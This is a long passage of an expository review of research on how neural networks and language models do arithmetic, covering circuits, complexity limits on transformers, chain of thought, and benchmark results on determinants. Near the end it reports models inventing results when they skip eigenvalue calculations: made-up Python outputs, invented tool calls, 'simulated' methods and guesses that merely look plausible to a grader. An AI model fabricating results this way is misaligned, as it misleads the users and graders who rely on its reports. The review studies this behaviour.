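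Networks trained on this task first memorise the sums in their training set. Much later, they suddenly begin to get new sums right, which researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that by then the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

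A network has no direct way to add angles, but it can store their sines and cosines and use the identities from school trigonometry. In the formulas below, A and B are the angles of the two numbers, and C is the angle of a possible answer c:

```
angle of a number n:   2πkn/113, with a fixed whole number k
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
score of c = cos(A + B − C)
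           = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C
```

The score is 1 when c is the correct sum and lower for every other c. But with k = 1, the wrong answers next to the correct one score 0.998, so a little noise could make one of them score highest. With k = 28, those neighbours score only 0.01, but a number four places away scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer scores high for all of them.

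*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls this the trigonometric algorithm. Nanda and colleagues checked it against the network's weights and activations and ablated individual frequencies. They found that the algorithm formed gradually during training, before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when the network removed the remnants of memorisation, which had been interfering with the algorithm.

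*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock and describes an alternative that some networks learn, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The direction of the midpoint still depends on the sum, but if the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, so one copy can give a strong signal where another's is weak. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention can change which method it learns.

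An orderly method may also look disordered because researchers are analysing it with the wrong tools. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier process than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent mess comes from using a frequency analysis suited to addition. In the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

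Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to do ordinary addition on whole numbers of several digits and verified its complete method, including the rare cases. But all of these networks learned only arithmetic. A general language model learns addition alongside everything else in its training text, and it can do well on most of that text without adding perfectly.

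### Periodic number codes in large models

Large language models do show traces of the same mathematics. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the lists of numbers that models use to represent the tokens 0 to 999. In every model they studied, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, these lists had patterns that repeat each time the represented number increases by 2, 5 or 10.

Such patterns are weak evidence of arithmetic, though. Fu and colleagues also found them in older word representations, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern with period 10, but a probe did no better than guessing at recovering a number's last digit from the LSTM, because numbers with the same last digit differed too much in other ways. On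 a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 100, the probe scored 85 on the transformer.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the researchers altered the periodic code and changed the model's answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Although the model represents the months as points on a circle, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February a few layers later, rather than moving six steps round a circle of twelve. When the researchers copied the relevant activity into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, which is consistent with a code that repeats every 100.

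In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, perform most of this computation. Switching them off cut accuracy on the plain additions from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 give remainders of 0, 2, 2 and 2. These fit 22 but also 2 and 42, so the groups with periods 50 and 100 are needed to distinguish them.

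Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, much like the third rule in the table above. Removing only these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify most of the 28 neurons as modulo heuristics, which is a fair description of each one on its own. But in this layer at least, the neurons are more organised than a "bag" of separate rules. Feucht and colleagues show that each group's contributions add up to an arrow pointing to the right place on a circle.

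### Is a set of partial answers an algorithm?

The definition of an algorithm allows parallel and approximate steps, so a model that estimates a sum and looks up its last digit could still be following one.

If a procedure estimates a sum with an error of less than 5 and also finds the exact last digit, the nearest number to the estimate with that last digit is always the correct answer. Any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, so it is more than 5 away from the estimate. For 36 + 59, the estimate of 92 is off by 3, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

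Remainders can do the same job because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders after division by 4 and by 25 determine any whole number from 0 to 99. For example, 95 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 3 and 20. Some computer hardware adds numbers this way because it can work on each remainder separately, with no carries between them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets the Clock and the Pizza as two forms of a single algorithm, an approximate version of this theorem. On that view, a network that combines partial answers can be carrying out an algorithm for addition.

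The case against calling the method an algorithm is that it may not guarantee a correct answer. The argument about the last digit needs an estimate that is never off by 5 or more, and the graph for 36 + 59 can't show that this holds for other sums. Llama3-8B makes mistakes on numbers within the range that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so its method has no such guarantee. The support from its neurons adds up, and if the correct number gets too little, the model outputs another number. There is no sign of a later step that corrects the error.

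The guarantee is the better test, for the reasons given in the previous section, and Llama3-8B's method fails it. A tester could check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku passes for two-digit sums by running all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, always taking the most probable token. If every answer were correct, the model would contain an algorithm for that range, in the same sense that a complete lookup table is one. Knowing how the calculation works would still help predict how the model handles larger numbers or a different format.

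### From symbols to words, and from Llama to other models

If the heuristic neurons only worked for bare symbols, they would explain little about how models handle arithmetic in the word problems and code that people give to chatbots. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, therefore gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as short word problems and as Python code. The format greatly affected accuracy, with Llama-3-8B getting 97% of the multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

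Even so, the most important neurons overlapped considerably between formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the performance, and removing them reduced performance much more than removing randomly chosen ones. For calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications.

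Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, and that the failures come from the state it is in. The repair percentages overstate the evidence for this. Many of these neurons respond to the result, so copying their activity also copies much of the correct answer. The test shows that they can drive the answer in every format, but it doesn't explain why they had the wrong activity in the failed run. The error may have started earlier, for instance when the model read the word problem. A separate check on what the shared neurons do also gave mixed results. On average, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, though a looser measure of overlap was much higher.

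In the previous section's kiwi question, the models that subtracted the five small kiwis did the arithmetic correctly (190 − 5 = 185). Their error came earlier, in the choice of operation, so better addition neurons would not have prevented it.

Models that write numbers one digit at a time start with the leftmost digit, so they have to anticipate the carry from columns they haven't written yet. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this by having Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, add three ten-digit numbers. Their probes could detect both the sum of the digits in the current column and the carry coming into it. This is much closer to the school method than anything in the graph for 36 + 59.

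The carry, however, appears to be a rounded estimate. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, which makes 151, or 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a slightly noisy version of the 1.51. Noise hardly matters at this value, but when the value is close to a whole number, noise can push the estimate past that number and make the digit wrong by one. A standard deviation of 0.05 fitted their data best, and with that much noise a true value of 0.98 would produce a wrong carry about a third of the time.

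The errors clustered near whole numbers, as this account predicts. Shifting the internal activity towards a higher carry also changed the digit the model wrote, and cases near the boundary needed a smaller shift. The carry is clearly the weak point. A correction scheme that combined the probes' column sums with their estimated carries got 86.7% of the digits right, compared with 96.0% when it used the true carries. So Qwen3-4B seems to have the steps of the school algorithm, but it approximates the carry, which the algorithm needs to be exact.

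The periodic code may be less central in newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma4-12B, a Google model that also writes numbers one digit at a time. They located the part of its internal activity that controls the answer to a small sum. Within that part, the directions that best matched a periodic code accounted for only 23% of the effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. An account of addition based on one family of models may therefore not apply to another.

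Gemma also evidently has the whole answer available before it writes any of it. For pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, Juan and colleagues swapped the part of the activity that doesn't affect the current digit. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the other number. They studied broad directions in the activity, not individual neurons, so it is unclear whether Gemma arrives at the answer through range and modulo rules like Llama's or in some other way.

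## What one pass can compute and what written steps add

A network can add two small numbers in one pass because it can work out the sum's rough size and last digit at the same time. Gaussian elimination is harder to do in one pass because each step depends on earlier ones. The solver needs the results of the first round of subtractions to find the second pivot, and the results of the second round to find the third.

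Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers. If every dependent step takes at least one layer, a network with 50 layers can carry out at most 50 such steps in a row. More neurons per layer let it do more at once, but not more steps in a row. Writing lifts this limit because each new token goes back into the first layer, so the next pass can start from the result of the last one. A solution of 1,000 tokens gives the model up to 50,000 layers in sequence.

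This is a good intuition but not a proof, because a network doesn't have to imitate elimination. You can find out whether a light is on after 100 presses of its switch by following it press by press, or by counting the presses and checking whether the total is even. Similarly, mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to compute a determinant in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows only like the square of the logarithm of the matrix's size, given enough processors. A proof that one pass is not enough has to rule out every method, including undiscovered ones.

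### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists approach this through Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can all work at once, so depth measures how long a calculation takes when there is no shortage of helpers. Two classes of problems matter here:

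- *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1), and a gate can take any number of inputs.
- *NC1* contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes only a few inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a constant number of layers.

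In both classes, the number of gates may grow like any fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. TC0 is large enough to include adding up a long list of long numbers and deciding whether a list of bits has an even number of ones.

NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most theorists believe it contains more, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that TC0 might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. Impossibility results that rest on TC0 therefore depend on unproved assumptions.

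A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof that Kolaitis and Sengupta outline replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Attention is the hardest operation to replace because it averages numbers from every position in the text, but majority gates can do this in a constant number of layers of gates. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit has a fixed depth. The proof requires a limit on precision, usually that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

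### The theorem on linear systems

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this result to systems of linear equations. To avoid fractions and rounding, they did all arithmetic modulo a fixed prime number p. Modulo 5, for instance, 2 ÷ 3 = 4 because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The number of layers is fixed.
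- The numbers inside the network have the limited precision just described.
- The width of the network grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of unknowns.
- TC0 and NC1 are different.

Under these assumptions, no such transformer can directly output the right answer to every system with a unique solution once the number of unknowns exceeds some threshold m.

The proof turns a different problem into a linear system. Imagine five cups with a ball under the first, and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. By a theorem that David Barrington published in 1986, finding where the ball ends up is as hard as any problem in NC1. (With four cups it is easier, and the argument fails.) Now let x(i,c) be 1 if the ball is under cup c after i moves, and 0 otherwise. If the seventh move swaps cups 1 and 2, it gives these equations:

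```
x(7,1) = x(6,2)
x(7,2) = x(6,1)
x(7,3) = x(6,3)
x(7,4) = x(6,4)
x(7,5) = x(6,5)
```

Five more equations fix the starting position, and one last unknown represents the answer, for example whether the ball ends under cup 1. The system has exactly one solution, which gives the ball's position after every move. Writing the equations in parallel is easy because each depends on at most one move. So if a fixed-depth transformer could solve every linear system directly, adding this translation would give a constant-depth circuit for the cup problem, and TC0 would equal NC1. Feng and colleagues put the answer first in the list of unknowns, so the transformer has to produce it in a single pass.

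A person could solve these equations without arithmetic, by copying a 1 from line to line, so the only difficulty is the length of the chain.

In this theorem, "cannot solve" means failing on at least one system, so a network could still get nearly all of them right. The theorem also doesn't identify a particular m. Modulo 5, there are only 5¹², or about 244 million, ways to write three equations in three unknowns, and a large enough network could store the answers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model fails on a 3 by 3 system.

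### Writing out the elimination

For the other half of their result, Feng and colleagues designed a transformer's weights by hand. It has four layers with five attention heads each, and its width doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. It writes out a version of Gaussian elimination that clears each unknown from all the other equations, above as well as below, so that the last line gives the solution. On every pass, its layers do the following:

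1. The first layer counts the separators in the text so far, which shows how many equations and how many elimination steps the text already contains.
2. The second layer locates the current equation within the current step and marks equations that could supply the next pivot.
3. The third layer selects the first marked equation and works out whether the next token is a number, an unknown or punctuation.
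4. If the next token is a number, the fourth layer copies four coefficients from the previous step and computes the new one from them.

In the first section's system, for example, B′ needs a coefficient for y. The fourth layer would copy the coefficients of y and x, which are 3 and 2 in equation B and 1 and 1 in equation A. It would then compute 3 − (1 ÷ 1) × 2 = 1. Four coefficients modulo 5 have only 625 combinations, so the network can keep all the results in a lookup table. Each pass looks up a few numbers and adds one token to the written text, which serves as the memory, so no single pass has to solve the system.

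Every step rewrites all the equations, so the written solution's length grows roughly as the cube of the number of unknowns. "Constant" refers only to the numbers of layers and neurons, since the weights get larger as the limit on the number of unknowns rises. With ordinary fractions in place of remainders, the coefficients can get longer from one step to the next, so a fixed lookup table would not be enough.

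Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on a million examples each, with three, four or five unknowns. Networks with three layers learned to write out the elimination almost perfectly, although a solution with five unknowns runs to about 500 tokens. Networks that had to answer directly did much worse, even with five layers. The researchers took this as support for their theory. The result fits the theory, but their theorem doesn't rule out direct answers for five unknowns, so a more cautious reading is that the written procedure is much easier to learn from a million examples.

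### How much writing is enough

Writing a few extra tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute in one pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains this for transformers that write a constant number of tokens. A circuit can try every possible short text at once and then pick out the one the model would have written. If the vocabulary has two symbols and the model writes ten, there are only 1,024 texts to try. With a small fixed vocabulary, the same method works when the number of written tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that logarithmically many steps don't take a transformer beyond what it can do in one pass.

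Transformers can solve more problems when they write out more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can solve problems like the five cups, for instance by writing the ball's position after every move. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They add that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

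In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026), Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved that enough of an increase in steps always lets transformers solve more problems. For an input of length n, about n^1.01 steps are enough to solve some problems that no transformer can solve in about n steps, and the same holds for larger budgets. Unlike the theorem on linear systems, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture about complexity classes.

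All these results concern idealised transformers and depend on the details of the idealisation. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), a transformer whose attention heads can each look at only one position needs a number of written steps at least proportional to the input's length to tell whether a list has an even number of ones. A transformer that can average over positions can do it in a single layer.

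### Shortcuts that replace many steps

The counting method for the light switch is what *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a shortcut. The paper studies finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. A shortcut reproduces T steps of such a machine with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

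Every finite automaton has a shortcut. With the five cups, a network can combine the moves before working out where the ball is. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the network can merge 100 moves into 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, which takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps. For many automata, including the light switch, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. The five cups need more layers as the number of moves grows, unless TC0 equals NC1.

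A shortcut of this kind is exact, so it counts as an algorithm, but the shortcuts that networks learn may not be exact. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, the best training run was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The result for five objects is consistent with the theory because seven rounds of merging can fit into 16 layers.

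The networks did worse on test sequences that differed from those in training. On the light-switch task, each symbol in training had an even chance of being a press. Accuracy fell as the researchers made presses more or less common, and it was poor when the total number of presses was one that had rarely come up in training. In 100 fair coin flips, the number of heads is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that counts presses gets almost no training in deciding whether 80 is even. Liu and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, though they did not fully work out what the trained networks compute. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

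Transformers trained to write down the state after each symbol, with attention biased towards recent tokens, stayed perfectly accurate on both the shifted and the longer sequences. Each pass only had to update the last written state, which is the same small task at position 200 as at position 20.

### Faith and Fate

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that large language models do something less orderly, and mostly match fragments of calculations they have seen in training. They used three tasks:

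- multiplying numbers of up to five digits;
- logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and with which pet;
- choosing numbers from a list, no two of them adjacent, to get the largest sum.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 55% and 59% of the time, and accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems. Researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on written steps gave the same pattern. They also spent $90,000 continuing the training long after it had stopped helping, to see whether the model would suddenly generalise as the small networks in the previous section did, but it did not.

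To test the matching idea, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate result to the results it depends on. They checked how often each piece of a test calculation, together with everything leading up to it, had appeared in training. Pieces of the problems that the models got right had appeared significantly more often than pieces of the problems they got wrong. Even when a product was wrong, its first or last digits were often right, and a solver can get these without the full calculation. The last digit of 47 × 86, for example, depends only on 7 × 6. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size missing from the training data, 82.3% of their correct answers followed written steps with at least one error.

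This is good evidence that the models did not reliably follow the multiplication procedure. The link with training frequency is weaker evidence of matching, because the common pieces may also be the easy ones, such as those with small digits. A solver that used a general method but sometimes made mistakes would also do better on those. The collapse on larger problems is stronger evidence, but larger problems also put digits in unfamiliar positions, which contributed to the failures of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained.

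### Cannot represent, did not learn, did not execute

When a model gets a problem wrong, there are three quite different things one might conclude:

- *It cannot represent the method.* No setting of the weights would make this kind of network solve every such problem under the given conditions. Only a proof can establish this, and the proof may depend on whether the model is allowed to write steps.
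- *It did not learn the method.* Suitable weights exist, but training did not find them. Success by a similar network after different training is good evidence for this.
- *It did not execute the method reliably.* The model usually carries out the right steps but sometimes makes a slip, such as a wrong sign. One would expect such errors to vary between attempts and to become more likely as the solution gets longer.

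People often confuse what a model can compute in one pass, what it can compute with written steps, and what a trained chatbot can do. The theorem on linear systems covers only a single pass, so it doesn't rule out chatbots solving such systems by writing out steps. The result on polynomially many steps guarantees that suitable weights exist for each problem in that class, but not that a given chatbot has them.

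*Faith and Fate* also mixes claims about what transformers can compute with claims about what they learn. Dziri and colleagues suggest that transformers could be "inherently limited" on tasks such as multiplication, but they also note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. A product, for example, is a sum of shifted copies of one number, and adding a long list of numbers is in TC0. Their results therefore concern what particular models learned and how reliably they carried it out.

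Other experiments with written steps make the broad conclusion look too pessimistic. The light-switch networks that wrote down each state handled longer inputs perfectly. Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions with up to 15 operators, and it still did well on expressions with 16 to 18, a small extension. So whether a transformer fails beyond its training range depends on the task, the written format and the training. The models in *Faith and Fate* are also long out of date, and the strongest models of 2026 prove research theorems that need far longer chains of reasoning than multiplying three-digit numbers does.

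Carrying out the steps correctly remains a separate problem. Dziri and colleagues sorted the errors in written solutions and found that correct steps applied to earlier wrong values usually outnumbered new mistakes, which suggests that the models could often do the individual steps correctly. They also argued mathematically that small error rates add up over long calculations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early experiment in which writing out intermediate steps raised a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to only 20.1%. It also cites work in which much of the benefit of written reasoning came from carrying out symbolic steps, which external solvers still did better.

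The remedy depends on why the model fails. Writing out steps can help a model that has too few layers for the problem, and training on different examples or in a different format can help one that never learned the method. If the model has learned the method but makes mistakes applying it, checking each line or using a program for the arithmetic makes more sense.

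## Choosing a method: determinants, elimination and wasted steps

A model can carry out every step of a valid method correctly and still do far more work than the problem requires. For example, as a matrix grows, computing its determinant by cofactor expansion soon takes far more arithmetic operations than Gaussian elimination.

### Counting the operations

Expanding an n by n determinant along its first row produces n smaller determinants, and the solver multiplies each of them by one entry of the row. Elimination clears the first column instead. Each of the n − 1 lower rows takes one division to find the multiplier and n − 1 multiplications to update the rest of the row. One further multiplication brings the pivot into the final product, and the matrix that remains is one size smaller. If C(n) and G(n) count the multiplications and divisions, then

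```
expansion:     C(1) = 0    C(n) = n × (C(n − 1) + 1)
elimination:   G(1) = 0    G(n) = G(n − 1) + n(n − 1) + 1
```

| Size | Full expansion | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 by 4 | 40 | 23 |
| 5 by 5 | 205 | 44 |
| 10 by 10 | 6,235,300 | 339 |

Expanding a determinant takes slightly fewer operations than elimination for matrices up to 3 by 3, so a student or a model that expands a 3 by 3 determinant has chosen sensibly. For a 20 by 20 matrix, expansion would take more than 130 years on a computer doing a billion multiplications a second, whereas elimination takes 2,679 operations.

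Full expansion takes so many multiplications partly because it repeats work. For a 5 by 5 determinant, it calculates sixty 2 by 2 determinants, only ten of which are different. A solver who stores and reuses each result needs 75 multiplications instead of 205. So the amount of work depends on both the method and how the solver carries it out.

### Ten models and 5 by 5 determinants

LinAlg-Bench, mentioned in the first section, shows which methods models use when they are prompted to show their working but no method is suggested. Agarwal and colleagues gave ten models 660 problems on matrices with whole-number entries, 220 for each size from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5. The nine tasks ranged from adding up a matrix's diagonal to finding determinants and eigenvalues. Each model tried each problem once, between December 2025 and May 2026, without tools and at temperature 0, so the software took the most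 probable token at each step.

The models had little trouble with 3 by 3 determinants. The table shows the results for larger ones, with 50 problems at each size. Some solutions mixed the two methods, so a model's shares don't always add up to 100%.

| Model | Correct, 4 by 4 | Correct, 5 by 5 | Expansion, 5 by 5 | Elimination, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 82% |
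| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 8% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98% | 90% | 12% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 74% | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 54% | 28% | 72% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 36% | 86% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 12% | 86% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26% | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(The paper gives different 5 by 5 scores for four of these models in another place, for instance 54% for Mistral Large. The scores above are the ones that match its totals.)

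Agarwal and colleagues sort the models by their scores on the 5 by 5 determinants into a top tier (at least 74%), a middle tier (36 to 54%) and a bottom tier (0 to 12%). Three of the four top models mostly used elimination, and all four bottom models mostly used expansion. Gemini 3.1 Pro used expansion less as the matrices grew, from 30% of the time at 4 by 4 to 8% at 5 by 5. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B used expansion for every determinant at both sizes.

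The table contains some evidence that choosing the more laborious method was not why the weak models failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B used the two methods in the same proportions, yet one got 74% right and the other none. o1 and Gemini made no mistakes, even on the few determinants they expanded. The stronger models may be better both at choosing a method and at arithmetic.

Notation also affected accuracy. On a subset of 30 of the 5 by 5 determinants, GPT-5.2 got 14 right when the matrix was written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, and 26 or 27 when it was written as a plain table or a list. Mistral Large got 17 right in LaTeX but only 4 or 5 in the other two formats. Since only the notation changed, neither model was reliably carrying out a general method.

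### From wrong signs to invented results

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the first error in each of the 1,156 wrong answers. A language model did most of the labeling, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 92.6% of the 593 answers they checked by hand. As the matrices grew from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5, the share of failures that began with a wrong sign fell from 33% to 17%. The share in which the model being tested made up results or gave up on the calculation rose from 17% to 47%.

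Expansion is especially prone to sign errors because the terms must alternate between plus and minus, both in the original determinant and in every smaller one. In one 5 by 5 solution, GPT-4o gave the first four terms the signs plus, minus, minus, plus, then made the same kind of mistake in the 4 by 4 determinants. Of the 101 wrong answers on 4 by 4 determinants, 84 began with a sign error.

The invented results came mainly from eigenvalue problems. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number that makes the determinant zero when subtracted from every diagonal entry. Finding the eigenvalues of a 5 by 5 matrix by hand means expanding a determinant that contains an unknown and then solving an equation of degree five. The ten models together gave 4 correct answers to 300 such problems, three from DeepSeek-V3.2 and one from o1. Eigenvalue problems account for 237 of the 312 invented or abandoned solutions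 at 5 by 5, and determinants for 72, so the overall shift in errors reflects eigenvalue problems more than determinants.

In 205 of the eigenvalue failures, the model set up the problem, wrote that it was complicated, and skipped the calculation. Many of these solutions contained the invented tool calls mentioned in the first section. GPT-5.2 wrote valid Python code and then made up its output, and Qwen3-235B labelled its method "Numerical Diagonalisation (Simulated)". Gemini repeated the rule against using tools before giving whole-number eigenvalues.

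Some of the made-up answers were not arbitrary. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to its *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, and multiply to its determinant. The equations in the first section have diagonal coefficients 1, 3 and 2, so the trace is 6. The guess 1, 2, 3 has the right sum, but its product is 6 and the determinant is −1. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 eigenvalue guesses given without supporting work. Nine had the right sum and 17 respected a general limit on how large eigenvalues can be, but only one had the right product. The trace of a 5 by 5 matrix takes four additions, while the product requires the determinant, which the model had avoided computing. The guesses relied on a heuristic that makes an answer look plausible, and a grader who checked only the sum would have accepted nearly half of them.

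### Telling the models to use elimination

If the choice of method caused the failures on determinants, making a model use elimination should help. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on the five models that had relied on expansion and done poorly. They gave each model 5 by 5 determinants it had previously got wrong, with a new prompt that prohibited expansion and told the model to reduce the matrix to triangular form, keep track of row swaps, and multiply the diagonal entries.

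It helped very little. Among responses that contained an answer, Mistral Large solved 7 of 26, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1 of 19, and GPT-4o solved 1 of 48. Llama-3.3-70B solved none of 30 and Qwen2.5-72B none of 48. The models usually set up the elimination correctly but made an arithmetic mistake around the third or fourth step, when they first had to calculate with fractions from earlier steps. They then used the wrong fraction in every later row.

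This is good evidence that four of the models could not reliably carry out elimination on matrices of this size, so their preference for expansion was not the main obstacle. The result for Mistral Large is less clear, and elimination may have helped it somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues say that its 27% is no meaningful recovery compared with its ordinary score of 36%, but it had originally solved none of these particular problems. If it could also use elimination to solve the 18 problems it had got right before, it would score at least 25 out of 50. Nobody tested whether it could, or how many of the 26 it would have solved on a second attempt with the old prompt.

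### Why the longer method can be safer

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that expansion, despite its cost, suits a model that writes text, because it consists of many separate calculations with whole numbers. Elimination is a shorter chain of calculations in which each depends on the fractions before it. A small example shows the difference:

```
3  1  2
2  4  1
1  2  5
```

Expansion gives 3 × 18 − 1 × 9 + 2 × 0 = 45. The solver can find the 18, the 9 and the 0 in any order, using only whole numbers. Elimination subtracts two thirds of the top row from the second row and one third of it from the third, which leaves

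```
3    1     2
0  10/3  −1/3
0   5/3  13/3
```

Subtracting half of the second row from the third turns 13/3 into 9/2, and 3 × 10/3 × 9/2 is again 45. But if the solver writes 1/3 instead of −1/3, the last entry becomes 25/6 and the determinant 125/3. (A careful solver would notice, because a matrix of whole numbers always has a whole-number determinant.)

The spread of errors can't fully explain the difference, because a single uncorrected slip in an expansion also makes the final answer wrong, even if the other terms are unaffected. Keeping the terms separate makes a slip easier to find and repair, but this only helps if someone checks the work. Without such repairs, expansion is safer only if its individual steps go wrong much less often than elimination's. If a model slips in 0.1% of its multiplications, it will get through the 205 multiplications of a full 5 by 5 expansion without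 a slip about 81% of the time. Elimination, with 44 operations, does slightly worse than this if its slip rate is 0.5%.

A difference of that size is believable. Subtracting one fraction from another requires finding a common denominator, multiplying several whole numbers and usually cancelling, so the count of 44 understates the work a model has to write out. The fractions also become more complicated. Without row swaps, the last pivot is the determinant of the matrix divided by the determinant of the matrix without its last row and column. In the example, this is 45/10, or 9/2 in lowest terms. For a 5 by 5 matrix, both determinants can easily have four digits.

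Erwin Bareiss published a version of elimination without fractions in 1968. The solver cross-multiplies first and then divides by the previous pivot, and this division always comes out whole. In the example, the first stage gives 10 and −1 in the second row and 5 and 13 in the third. The second stage gives (10 × 13 − 5 × (−1))/3 = 45, which is the determinant. A 5 by 5 matrix takes 74 multiplications and divisions this way, still far fewer than 205. The prompt in the experiment didn't mention this option, and the models worked with fractions. The results therefore show that these models are bad at elimination with fractions, and they might do better with Bareiss's version.

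As another compromise, DeepSeek-V3.2 expanded most of its 5 by 5 determinants but looked for zeros first and simplified the smaller determinants along the way. Each zero in the expanded row removes a 4 by 4 determinant, which saves 41 multiplications, and adding a multiple of one row to another can create zeros without changing the result. This approach uses the main idea of elimination but needs less arithmetic with fractions. However, the shortcut can introduce errors. In one solution, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly calculated a new entry as −10 but then treated it as zero, so it skipped a 4 by 4 determinant that it needed.

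### Is it a limit of working memory?

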